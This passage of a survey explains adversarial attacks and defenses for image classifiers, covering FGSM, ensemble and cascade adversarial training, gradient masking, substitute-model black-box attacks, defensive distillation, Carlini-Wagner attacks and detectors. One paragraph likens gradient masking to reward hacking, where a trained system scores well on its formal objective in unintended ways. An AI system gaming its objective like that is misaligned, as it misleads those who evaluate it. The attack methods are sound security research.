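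On ImageNet, the basic method often makes the network mistake one breed of dog for another. To cause more serious mistakes, Kurakin and colleagues also targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, by stepping down the gradient of that class's loss. When they printed the altered images and photographed the prints with a phone, the network still misclassified a large fraction of them.

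FGSM roughly halved the accuracy of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, even at the smallest values of ε, but accuracy then stayed about the same until ε reached 32. If the loss were close to linear, as in the linear explanation, the damage would have kept growing with ε. The iterative attack toward the least likely class fooled the same kind of network on more than 99% of images, because it could adjust the direction of its steps as the gradient changed.

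### Adversarial training on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Inception v3 on one-step attacks, using 50 machines. They replaced 16 of the 32 images in every batch with adversarial versions and gave each of these 0.3 times the weight of a clean image in the loss. They found that training with a single value of ε protected the network only against attacks with that value, so they drew a new ε of up to 16 levels for each image. Most of their adversarial training images came from a one-step attack toward the least likely class. The table gives the percentage of images that the networks classified correctly.

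| Attack | Training | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely class | Standard | 78.4 | 30.8 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| One step, least likely class | Adversarial | 77.6 | 73.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| Iterative, least likely class | Standard | 78.3 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Iterative, least likely class | Adversarial | 77.4 | 29.1 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
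| Basic iterative | Standard | 78.3 | 31.4 | 28.1 | 26.4 | 25.9 |
| Basic iterative | Adversarial | 77.4 | 30.0 | 25.2 | 23.5 | 23.2 |

The defended network lost only about four percentage points of accuracy against the attack it had trained on. But it classified 1.5% of images correctly against the iterative attack toward the least likely class at ε = 16, and it did slightly worse than the undefended network against the basic iterative attack. Training on random noise again didn't help. In a shorter run, a network trained on random changes of ±ε had 32.7% accuracy on FGSM examples at ε = 16, compared with 36.7% for a network with no such training.

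Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on adversarial examples from iterative attacks. This took a lot of computation and produced no robustness. They suspected that much larger networks might be necessary, because wider networks had consistently resisted one-step attacks better.

They also found that when they used FGSM for both training and testing, the network classified more of the FGSM images correctly (87.0% at ε = 16) than clean images (76.6%). They attributed this to what they called label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the change, and the change is simple and predictable, so a network that has seen many of them can learn to read the label from it. The effect vanished when they trained and tested with the least likely class instead, and also with iterative attacks. They advised against testing a defense with any one-step attack that uses the correct label.

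A later experiment suggests that label leaking doesn't fully explain why networks trained on one-step attacks can classify attacked images better than clean ones. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on one-step examples aimed at the least likely class, so the changes it learned from didn't encode the correct label. It still classified 95.2% of FGSM images correctly at ε = 16, compared with 92.3% of clean ones. They found that in such networks the gradient at a slightly altered image could point partly against the gradient at the original, apparently because training had changed the gradient. Continuing in the original direction then lowers the loss and makes the image easier to classify.

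Kurakin and colleagues had nevertheless concluded that a network trained on one-step examples has some indirect protection from black-box attackers. Between undefended ImageNet networks at ε = 16, 47% to 59% of successful FGSM examples transferred, but only 9% to 15% of those from the iterative attack toward the least likely class did. Iterative attacks, which their defense couldn't stop, therefore seemed to be of little use to a black-box attacker.

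### Substitute models and gradient masking

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues had meanwhile shown how much an outsider can do. The attacker in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) sees only the labels that a model assigns to chosen inputs. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018), which uses the attack to test other defenses, describes the procedure. The attacker

1. collects a small set of inputs and asks the target model to label them;
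2. trains a substitute network F on these labels;
3. creates a new input from each old one, by moving it in the direction that most changes the substitute's score for the label the target gave;
4. has the target label the new inputs, adds them to the set and trains the substitute again.

If O(x) is the target's label for x, and J_F(x)[O(x)] is the gradient of the substitute's score for that label, the new input is

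$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(J_F(x)[O(x)]\big)$$

where λ is the step size. These inputs probe the directions in which the substitute's output changes fastest, so each query says more about the target's decision boundary than a random input would. After a few rounds, the attacker runs an ordinary white-box attack such as FGSM on the substitute and sends the results to the target. With this method, Papernot and colleagues got a network hosted by the company MetaMind to misclassify 84.24% of their adversarial examples. The success rates against models hosted by Amazon and Google were 96.19% and 88.94%.

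The attack also evaded defenses that rely on gradient masking. A substitute trained on the target's labels learns roughly where the target's decision boundary is, without copying the flat or misleading gradients around it. An example that crosses the substitute's boundary will often cross the target's too.

This makes transfer useful as a test for gradient masking. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, including training a substitute model. If transferred examples fool a model more often than an attack on its own gradients does, the gradient attack must be missing adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues list this as a sign of gradient masking, along with one-step attacks that beat iterative ones and attacks that don't improve when the budget grows. They call masking that follows from a defense's design "obfuscated gradients". One-step training adds no component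 that masks gradients, so any masking must arise as the network learns.

### Why one-step training produces misleading gradients

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that it does arise there. One-step training looks for a network h that minimizes the average of

$$L\big(h(x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}),\,y\big)$$

The FGSM example depends on the gradient of h, so changing the weights changes both the example and the network's output on it. Training can make this loss small in two ways. The network can become robust, so that no image within the budget has a high loss, or it can develop a gradient that leads FGSM to a harmless image while harmful ones remain nearby.

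A one-pixel example illustrates the second possibility. Suppose the pixel has the value 0.50, the network misclassifies the image whenever the value exceeds 0.55, and the attacker can change it by at most 0.06. The attacker should raise the pixel. But if training has shaped the loss so that it falls slightly as the pixel rises from 0.50 to 0.501, the gradient has the wrong sign. FGSM then lowers the pixel to 0.44, where the label is still correct, and the example counts as a success in training. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

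They looked for signs of it in Kurakin's adversarially trained Inception v3. On 1,000 test images, the one-step attack toward the least likely class (Step-LL) achieved 19% of the loss that an iterative attack could reach on a standard network, but only 7% on the defended one. The defended network's gradient was larger on average (0.17, compared with 0.10 in the standard network), but it pointed in poor directions for the attack. On MNIST, adversarial training reduced FGSM's share of the achievable loss from 17% to about zero for one network.

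If the distortion is confined to the immediate surroundings of the image, an attacker can step out of it before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues used half the budget for a random step and the other half for a gradient step:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\mathcal N(0,I)\big), \qquad x^{\mathrm{adv}} = x' + (\epsilon-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(h(x'),y)\big)$$

Here α = ε/2, and the first expression moves each pixel up or down by α at random. The random step does almost no harm by itself, and the attack still computes just one gradient. They combined the attack with the least-likely-class target and tested it on ImageNet with ε = 16/256. The table gives error rates in percent. The last column shows the highest error that Step-LL examples from another network caused.

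| Network | Step-LL | Random step, then Step-LL | Two-step iterative | Transferred Step-LL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 69.6 | 80.0 | 86.3 | 43.8 |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 26.6 | 64.8 | 58.3 | 36.3 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 50.7 | 56.3 | 69.9 | 38.0 |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 21.4 | 37.5 | 41.6 | 31.0 |

For the defended Inception v3, replacing half of the gradient step with random signs raised the error from 26.6% to 64.8%. This attack also beat one that took two gradient steps, so the gradient at the original image was a worse guide than a random direction. In both defended cases, examples made on other networks also caused more errors than the network's own. This undermined Kurakin's conclusion about black-box attackers, who would naturally choose the one-step examples that transfer well. The gap was wider for one MNIST network, which after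 adversarial training misclassified 3.7% of its own FGSM examples but 29.3% of those from a different network.

A small gap of this kind had already appeared in 2014. The adversarially trained maxout network misclassified 17.9% of the FGSM examples made for it and 19.6% of those made for the undefended network. Papernot and colleagues had also fooled a network trained on small perturbations by using larger ones transferred from another network.

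Adding the random step to training didn't solve the problem. An MNIST network trained this way reached more than 90% accuracy on examples from the randomized attack, but only 18% against 20-step PGD.

### Ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the training attacks should not depend entirely on the network being trained. In ensemble adversarial training, some of the adversarial examples come from other, already trained networks that stay fixed. For each batch, the method picks one network at random from the fixed networks and the one in training, then replaces half of the images with Step-LL examples computed on that network. The network in training can't weaken the fixed networks' examples by distorting its own gradient. Computing those examples in advance can also reduce the computation per batch, although training took longer to converge.

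To test it, they transferred five kinds of attack from ImageNet networks that had not been used in training. The table gives error rates in percent, with the worst result of 20 such attacks in the last column. The number of fixed networks is in brackets.

| Network | Clean | White-box Step-LL | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, standard | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Inception v3, adversarial | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
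| Inception v3, ensemble (2) | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Inception v3, ensemble (3) | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2, standard | 19.6 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarial | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble (2) | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

The best network had an error rate of 27.0% under the worst transferred attack, not far above its 20.2% on clean images. Its white-box error under Step-LL rose because it had trained on fewer Step-LL examples generated from its own gradients. Adding a third fixed network gave almost no further protection against transfer and raised the white-box error considerably. Tramèr and colleagues inferred that the benefit came mainly from separating the attack from the network in training, and less from the variety of examples. The gradients did become a more accurate guide to the loss, as Step-LL's share of the achievable loss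 on Inception v3 recovered from 7% to 13% with two fixed networks and 18% with three.

They claimed robustness only against black-box attackers, who in their threat model know the architecture and training procedure but not the weights, and can't query the model. Against white-box iterative attacks and the attack with a random first step, they reported error rates similar to those of the ordinary adversarially trained network, which the random-step attack had fooled on 64.8% of images. They also warned that an attacker who could query the model and see its confidence scores might use them to estimate the gradient and then run the random-step attack. Their theorem bounds the error under a future black-box attack only if that attack isn't much stronger, on average, than the ones used in training.

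The defense had its first public trial in a contest that Google Brain organized for the NIPS 2017 conference (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*). Entrants submitted attacks and defenses for ImageNet classifiers, and a defense's score was its average accuracy over all the submitted attacks. The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 placed first of 70 in the first development round with 95.3%, and the runner-up scored 89.9%. These scores are higher than those in the table because the organizers had chosen easy images, on which the network scored 97.9% without an attack.

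After that round Tramèr and colleagues released the network, so other entrants could compute white-box attacks against it. Most of the top final entries still built on it. The overall winner, which used a new method of removing adversarial noise, averaged 95.3% but fell to 11.8% under some attacks. An entry that randomly perturbed images before passing them to the released network had the best worst-case result, 53.6%. The worst case is a better guide to security than the average, because an attacker would choose whichever attack works best.

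Na and colleagues later tested ensemble adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with 110-layer ResNets. At ε = 4 on the 0 to 255 scale, the basic iterative method reduced accuracy from 92.3% to 21.1%. The stronger attack of Carlini and Wagner, which searches for the smallest change that fools the network, left only 6 of 100 test images safe at the same ε. Ensemble adversarial training was more effective against black-box attacks, in which the attacker has no access to the weights. At ε = 16, the worst transferred attack still reduced the network's accuracy to 54.7%, compared with 27.9% for ordinary one-step training.

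### Cascade adversarial training

Na and colleagues began by observing that iterative examples seemed to transfer best between networks trained in the same way. They trained 20-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them at ε = 16 with iterative examples made on other networks. A standard network was 2.7% accurate on examples from another standard network and 60.1% accurate on examples from an adversarially trained one. An adversarially trained network was 55.8% accurate on examples from a standard network and 28.5% accurate on examples from another adversarially trained one.

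Cascade adversarial training uses this to obtain iterative examples with less computation. It first trains a network on one-step examples, then runs the iterative attack on that network once, for every training image and for budgets from 1 to 16, and stores the results. A second network trains on these stored images together with one-step examples generated on itself. Both networks start from the same initial weights, because Na and colleagues found that the iterative attack then produced more similar changes for the two networks.

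They added a penalty on the embedding, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final classification layer. If E is the embedding of a clean image and E_adv that of its adversarial version, the penalty is

$$L_{\mathrm{dist}} = \|E_{\mathrm{adv}} - E\|_2^2$$

For CIFAR-10, they preferred a version in which training moves only the adversarial embedding toward the clean one. The table compares their 110-layer networks. The last column shows for how many of 100 test images Carlini and Wagner's attack needed a change larger than 4 levels.

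| Training | Clean accuracy | Basic iterative, ε = 4 | Carlini and Wagner, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 92.3% | 9.2% | 4 |
| Ensemble | 92.3% | 21.1% | 6 |
| Cascade | 92.3% | 33.4% | 5 |
| Ensemble with penalty | 91.3% | 38.3% | 16 |
| Cascade with penalty | 91.5% | 42.5% | 15 |

Cascade training did best against the basic iterative method, which takes only five steps at this budget. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, cascade training alone left 5 images safe, compared with 4 for ordinary one-step training. Most of the improvement to 15 came with the embedding penalty, which helped ensemble training just as much. The combined method was less accurate against one-step attacks, scoring 69.1% on FGSM examples at ε = 16, compared with 95.2% for ordinary one-step training.

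Athalye and colleagues retested the combined defense on CIFAR-10 in 2018 with ε = 0.015, or just under 4 levels. They give its accuracy as 15% in one place and 16% in another, which matches what Na and colleagues had found with Carlini and Wagner's attack. They therefore could not lower the accuracy originally claimed, and they credited Na and colleagues with using a strong attack. A network trained on PGD examples kept more than 70% accuracy at the same ε.

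## Defensive distillation and the Carlini-Wagner attacks, 2015 to 2017

Adversarial training requires the defender to generate attacks throughout training, and its early forms protected mainly against the attack they used. In 2015, a group led from Pennsylvania State University proposed defensive distillation, which needs no adversarial examples. It trains a network twice, the second time on softened labels, and it cut one attack's success rate on MNIST from 95.89% to 0.45%. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, describe it as the state of the art at the time and note that it was broken within a year.

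### An attack that changes few pixels

That test used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which the same group introduced in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015). FGSM changes every pixel slightly, while JSMA changes a few pixels as much as possible, so its perturbations are naturally measured in L0. JSMA always targets a chosen class t.

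The attack starts from the network's Jacobian, which lists how fast each class's output F_j rises as each pixel x_i gets brighter. A useful pixel raises the target's output and lowers the total of the others, so its score is

$$S_i = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\,\left|\sum_{j\neq t}\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

if it does both, and zero otherwise. Very few pixels meet both conditions, so the attack scores pairs and adds up their derivatives. Papernot and colleagues give an example. One pixel raises the target's output at a rate of 5 but also raises the others' total at a rate of 0.1. A second lowers the others' total at a rate of 6 but lowers the target's output at a rate of 0.5. Each scores zero alone, but together they have rates of 4.5 and −5.9 and a score of 26.55. The attack sets the best pair to full brightness, recomputes the Jacobian, and repeats until the label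 changes or it reaches a limit on the number of pixels.

On MNIST, the attack reached the chosen label 97.10% of the time and changed an average of about 32 of the 784 pixels (4.02%). Each image took less than a second. The attack is impractical for large photographs because it searches over pairs of pixels, and an MNIST digit has about 307,000 pairs while an ImageNet image has tens of billions.

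F in the formula could stand for either the probabilities or the logits. Papernot and colleagues define it as the probabilities, but the rates in their example are only possible for logits. Probabilities always sum to 1, so anything that raises the target's probability at a rate of 5 must lower the others' total at the same rate. The ambiguity became important when the attack was used on distilled networks, because the two versions fail on them for different reasons.

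Another attack from November 2015 measured robustness more accurately than FGSM could. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, looked for the smallest L2 change that produces any wrong label. If a classifier decides between two classes by the sign of a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, the shortest way to the boundary is

$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w$$

DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current point, estimates the distance to the boundary with every other class, and steps to the nearest boundary. It repeats this until the label changes, then enlarges the total perturbation by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary.

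On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, DeepFool's average change was 0.19% of the image's L2 norm. FGSM, with ε just large enough to fool the network on 90% of images, needed 4.7%. Anyone who judged GoogLeNet by FGSM would have overestimated its robustness by a factor of about 25. On a CIFAR-10 network, L-BFGS found changes nearly as small as DeepFool's, but it took more than 50 seconds per image, while DeepFool took 1.1 seconds.

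### Training at a high temperature

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had developed distillation to compress networks: a small network learns to reproduce the probabilities of a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept both networks the same size and used the procedure to make the second one harder to fool. It relies on a softmax with a temperature T, which divides every logit:

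$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l(x)/T}}$$

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. At T = 100, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330, instead of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The defender then

1. trains a network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature;
2. runs it on the training images at that temperature and records its probabilities as soft labels;
3. trains a second network with the same architecture on the soft labels, still at that temperature;
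4. sets the temperature back to 1 and deploys the second network.

Papernot and colleagues gave two reasons why this should help. Soft labels carry information about how classes resemble each other. A badly written 7 might get the label "0.6 seven, 0.4 one", and a network that learns from it need not become overconfident about one ambiguous digit. They also pointed to the derivative of each output with respect to the pixels, which one can write as

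$$\nabla_x F_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{l\neq i} F_i F_l\,\big(\nabla_x z_i-\nabla_x z_l\big)$$

For given logits, a higher temperature T makes the network's output less sensitive to every pixel. Papernot and his colleagues expected the weights to retain this low sensitivity after T was set back to 1, but said that this needed further formal analysis. They also conceded that perfect training would make the second network identical to the first, so any benefit had to come from imperfect training.

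They tested the defense with JSMA on 100 images from each dataset, targeting all nine wrong labels for each image. The attack could change at most 112 pixel values, since they expected people to notice larger changes. The table gives the share of the 900 attempts per dataset that succeeded.

| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
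| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 50 | 1.45% | 6.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

The defense had little effect on accuracy. At T = 20, accuracy on clean images fell from 99.51% to 99.05% for the MNIST network and rose from 80.95% to 81.39% for the CIFAR-10 network. Distillation also shrank most input gradients to almost zero. Of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the number with an average gradient smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ rose from 8 without distillation to 7,908 at T = 100. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence that distillation made the learned function smoother.

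They acknowledged that other attacks, such as L-BFGS and FGSM, might still succeed, but argued that the defense would not "start an arms race". In their view, existing attacks were approximately optimal against any model, and an attacker who knew about the distillation had no clear way to use that knowledge.

### Why the gradients vanished

The logits grow in training as T rises, but the argument from the derivative treats them as fixed. The softmax depends only on z/T. If an ordinary network would have learned logits u, a network trained at temperature T can produce the same probabilities with logits z = Tu. The factor of T in the logits' derivatives then cancels the 1/T in the formula, and the output is exactly as sensitive as the ordinary network's. Measurements in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) fit this account. The absolute values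 of an image's ten logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary MNIST network and to 482 in one distilled at T = 100.

Defensive distillation hinders gradient-based attacks because the defender sets the temperature back to 1 without shrinking the logits. If an ordinary network separates the correct class from the runner-up by a logit gap of 5, the runner-up gets a probability of about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. A network trained at T = 100 needs a gap of 500 to give the same probability at that temperature. At T = 1, that gap gives the runner-up a probability of e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. Every term in the derivative contains the product of two different classes' probabilities, so if one probability is 1 and the rest are 0, the gradient is zero. An attack that follows the gradient of the probabilities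 can't make progress until the gap has shrunk to about 100, which is most of the way to the decision boundary.

Changing the temperature doesn't change the labels a distilled network gives, because dividing all the logits by the same number leaves the largest one largest. The network therefore has exactly the same adversarial examples at T = 1 as at T = 100. The tiny gradients in the 2015 experiments, which used 32-bit arithmetic, came from changing the temperature after training, an especially simple form of gradient masking.

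Papernot and colleagues also trained a network on labels that gave the correct digit 0.9 and every other digit 0.01, and JSMA still succeeded 86% of the time. They concluded that information about similar classes must matter, as their theory held, because these labels lacked it. But JSMA probably succeeded because a network can match such labels with a logit gap of only 4.5, so its gradients need not vanish.

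### Restoring the old attack

In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner got JSMA working again by dividing the logits by T before the softmax:

$$\hat F(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(Z(x)/T\big)$$

Papernot's group told Carlini and Wagner that they had run JSMA on the probabilities in the distillation tests, which is why it needed this correction. Running JSMA on the logits avoids the vanishing gradient but also fails, because it then treats all logits as equally important. If changing a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and a very unlikely class's logit by 15, the attack rejects the pixel, even though that class would still be very unlikely. Larger logits make such mistakes more common.

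They also simplified the choice of pixels. Their attack picks the pixel with the largest value of

$$2\,\frac{\partial \hat F_t}{\partial x_p}-\sum_j\frac{\partial \hat F_j}{\partial x_p}$$

The probabilities sum to 1, so the second term is zero, and the rule amounts to choosing the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest. The search over pairs was no longer necessary.

The corrected attack reached its target 96.4% of the time against an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, changing 36.4 pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time against an undistilled network, changing an average of 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner cautioned that this did not prove distillation makes networks weaker, because they had tuned the attack on distilled ones. But the 0.45% success rate reported the previous year was plainly due to a fault in the attack. They advised anyone whose defense stops an attack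 to find out why, in case the reason is superficial.

Papernot and McDaniel (2016) published results more favorable to the defense the same month, in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*. They ran FGSM on MNIST with ε = 0.3, and its success rate fell from 88.03% without distillation to less than 1.5% at T = 100. Their report doesn't discuss Carlini and Wagner's attack.

Vanishing gradients would also stop FGSM, but they may not be the whole explanation. In a longer paper that August, Carlini and Wagner wrote that distillation kept resisting FGSM even after they divided the logits by T, and that they couldn't explain why. FGSM is a weak attack in any case because it takes only one step. But *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) found that a targeted gradient-sign attack, much simpler than Carlini and Wagner's, also gets past defensive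 distillation.

### The attacks of August 2016

Dividing by T repairs an old attack against one particular defense. The August paper introduced new attacks that don't depend on the temperature. Carlini and Wagner started from Szegedy's problem of finding the smallest change δ that yields a chosen label t, and likewise replaced the condition on the label with a term to minimize:

$$\min_\delta\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

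They required f to be zero or negative exactly when the network outputs t, and compared seven functions with this aim. The one they chose measures how far the target's logit is behind the highest of the others:

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; 0\Big)$$

If the target's logit is 3 and the highest other logit is 8, f is 5, and following its gradient downward closes the gap. In a distilled network the logits might be 300 and 800, so f is 500 and its gradient is 100 times larger. Making the constant c 100 times smaller gives the same problem as before. Because f is computed directly from the logits, the attack avoids the softmax, where the gradient vanished.

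The choice of function mattered even on undefended networks. In a test on MNIST with random targets, the logit margin always succeeded, while the same margin computed from probabilities succeeded only 44% of the time. Cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, also always succeeded, but it needed an average L2 change of 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the logit margin. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the constant c. Functions based on probabilities are nearly flat around the original image and steep near the decision boundary, with average gradients measured at about 2⁻²⁰ at the image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. A constant large enough to move the search away from the original image is therefore far too large near the boundary, where the size of the change then has little effect on the optimization.

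To keep the pixels valid, the attack optimizes a new variable w instead of the pixels and sets

$$x' = \tfrac12\big(\tanh(w)+1\big)$$

The hyperbolic tangent is always between −1 and 1, so x′ is always between 0 and 1. A w of 0 gives a pixel value of 0.5, and a w of 2 gives 0.98. This lets the attacker use any optimizer, including ones that keep a running average of past gradients and work badly if something clips the pixels after each step. Carlini and Wagner used Adam, a common optimizer for training networks. The complete L2 attack is

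$$\min_w\; \big\|\tfrac12(\tanh(w)+1)-x\big\|_2^2 + c\, f\big(\tfrac12(\tanh(w)+1)\big)$$

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The new parameter κ sets how confident the misclassification has to be. The attack's loss function favors raising the target class's logit relative to the others until it leads the largest of them by κ, so a tie is enough when κ = 0 and a lead of 20 is needed when κ = 20.

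A binary search finds the smallest c that works, as in Tabacof and Valle's version of Szegedy's attack. When comparing the seven functions, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c per image and ran up to 10,000 optimizer steps for each value. They started from several random points near the image to avoid poor local minima. They also rounded the result to whole brightness levels, because rounding can undo changes this small.

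The L0 and L∞ attacks needed extra work because neither norm suits gradient descent. The L0 attack runs the L2 attack, permanently restores the pixel whose change contributes least to the result, and repeats until it can no longer find an adversarial example. It starts with all the pixels and shrinks the set it may change, unlike JSMA, which builds up a set of changed pixels. For L∞, penalizing only the largest change makes the optimizer alternate between two pixels without progress, so the attack penalizes every change above a threshold τ and lowers τ by 10% each time all the changes fit under it.

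On an undefended MNIST network with random targets, the L0 attack changed 16 pixels on average, while the two versions of JSMA changed 45 and 56. On Inception v3, the L∞ attack could produce any chosen label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value.

### What distillation added

Carlini and Wagner then ran all three attacks on networks distilled at T = 100, and every attack succeeded on every image. The table gives the average change for random targets, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

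| Measure | MNIST, standard | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value. That fits the MNIST results, but on CIFAR-10 distillation nearly doubled the L2 and L∞ changes needed to fool the network. The changes were still very small. The L∞ change was 0.023, or about 6 brightness levels out of 255, so requiring changes to be hard to see would not have stopped the attack.

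Raising the temperature did not make the networks more robust. When Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100, JSMA's success rate fell steeply as the temperature rose, as Papernot's group had reported. But the average L2 change that Carlini and Wagner's own attack needed was unrelated to the temperature, with a correlation of −0.05. The original table had therefore shown how quickly JSMA failed as the temperature rose.

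### High-confidence examples

The parameter κ provides a way to test a defense without using its gradients. Szegedy's experiments had already shown that enlarged changes transfer better between networks. A high-confidence adversarial example, made with a large κ, should transfer more often for the same reason, since it lies well past the decision boundary of the network it was made on.

Carlini and Wagner trained two ordinary networks on separate halves of MNIST and attacked one with examples made for the other. The share that transferred rose steadily with the confidence parameter κ and came close to 100% at κ = 20. Nearly all the examples also transferred to a distilled network, but only at κ = 40. Carlini and Wagner proposed testing defenses in general by making high-confidence examples on an undefended network and checking that they fail on the defended one. This test works even if a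 defense blocks gradients completely.

*EAD* (2017) repeated the transfer test with a related attack that adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute changes, β‖δ‖₁, to favor changing fewer pixels. With β = 0, it is the same as Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. Used directly, it also broke distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks 100% of the time at every temperature tested. When transferred from an undefended MNIST network to a distilled one, its examples succeeded nearly 99% of the time at κ = 50. Carlini and Wagner's attack peaked at nearly 88%, at κ = 40, which is lower than they had reported but still far too high for a working defense.

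### The revised method

Papernot and McDaniel accepted the result in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017). They wrote that attackers could evade the original method with a substitute model or with optimization attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's, and they attributed the second weakness to gradient masking. Their revision keeps the two rounds of training but leaves the temperature at 1 throughout, which removes the cause of the oversized logits.

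The information passed to the second network is now the first network's uncertainty. To measure it, they run the first network 20 times on each training image with dropout switched on, so that different random units are missing each time, and compute how much the logits vary. They call this variance σ(x). The second network has an additional "outlier" class, an idea from *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), which they had co-written. An image's new label divides its probability between the correct class and the outlier class:

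$$k_{\text{outlier}}(x) = \alpha\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\max_{x'}\sigma(x')},\qquad k_{\text{correct}}(x) = 1-k_{\text{outlier}}(x)$$

With α = 0.9, the training image for which the first network's outputs have the highest variance gets a label of 0.9 for "outlier" and 0.1 for its true digit. An image with half that variance gets 0.45 and 0.55. The second network should learn to label unfamiliar inputs as outliers, and the defense counts as successful if it either labels an adversarial example correctly or rejects it. An extra term in the training loss is supposed to help against very small changes to an input.

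They tested it only on MNIST. Clean accuracy was 97.28%, compared with 98.41% for the undefended network, and the defense rejected fewer than 1% of clean digits. FGSM, JSMA and an optimization attack modeled on Carlini and Wagner's had fooled the undefended network on 90.8%, 92.2% and 96.0% of images. The revised network correctly handled a large fraction of the FGSM and JSMA examples whose L2 change was below 4. The optimization attack still succeeded for κ between 2 and 2.5.

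Papernot and McDaniel also tested the revised defense with adversarial examples transferred from other networks, some undefended and some trained with the same defense. These succeeded about as often as direct attacks, which suggests that the revision avoided gradient masking. Papernot and McDaniel called their evaluation preliminary. No independent test of the method appears to have been published, and its remaining weakness against the strongest of their own attacks gives little reason to expect that it would hold up. Carlini and Wagner's attacks became a common test for other defenses, including the detectors proposed in 2017.

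Research on defensive distillation has continued. *Improving Defensive Distillation using Teacher Assistant* (2023) adds a third network between the teacher and the student, and still cites the 2015 attack success rates of 0.45% and 5.11%. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes that distillation is insufficient on its own and recommends combining it with adversarial training and detection.

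## Detecting or cleaning adversarial inputs, 2016 to 2018

As defenses like distillation failed, many groups gave up on classifying adversarial examples correctly and tried to detect and reject them instead. A detector only has to decide whether someone has tampered with an image, and in some settings rejection is enough. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, give the example of an autonomous drone that returns to base when it spots an adversarial input. They add that the operator of an online classifier could use failed attempts to identify and block the attacker.

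### Ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven recent papers. They fall into four groups by what they measure:

- Three use a second classifier. Grosse and colleagues added an "adversarial" class to the ordinary ones. Gong and colleagues trained a separate network to tell clean images from adversarial ones, and Metzen and colleagues trained one on the outputs of the classifier's inner layers.
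- Three use principal components, the directions in which the training data vary most. Hendrycks and Gimpel examined the components of the image, Li and Li those of the inner layers' outputs, and Bhagoji and colleagues classified images from the first few components alone.
- Two compare distributions. Grosse and colleagues tested whether two sets of images come from the same source, and Feinman and colleagues estimated how densely training images surround a new one.
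- Two check whether a prediction is stable, by switching off random units (Feinman and colleagues) or blurring the image (Li and Li).

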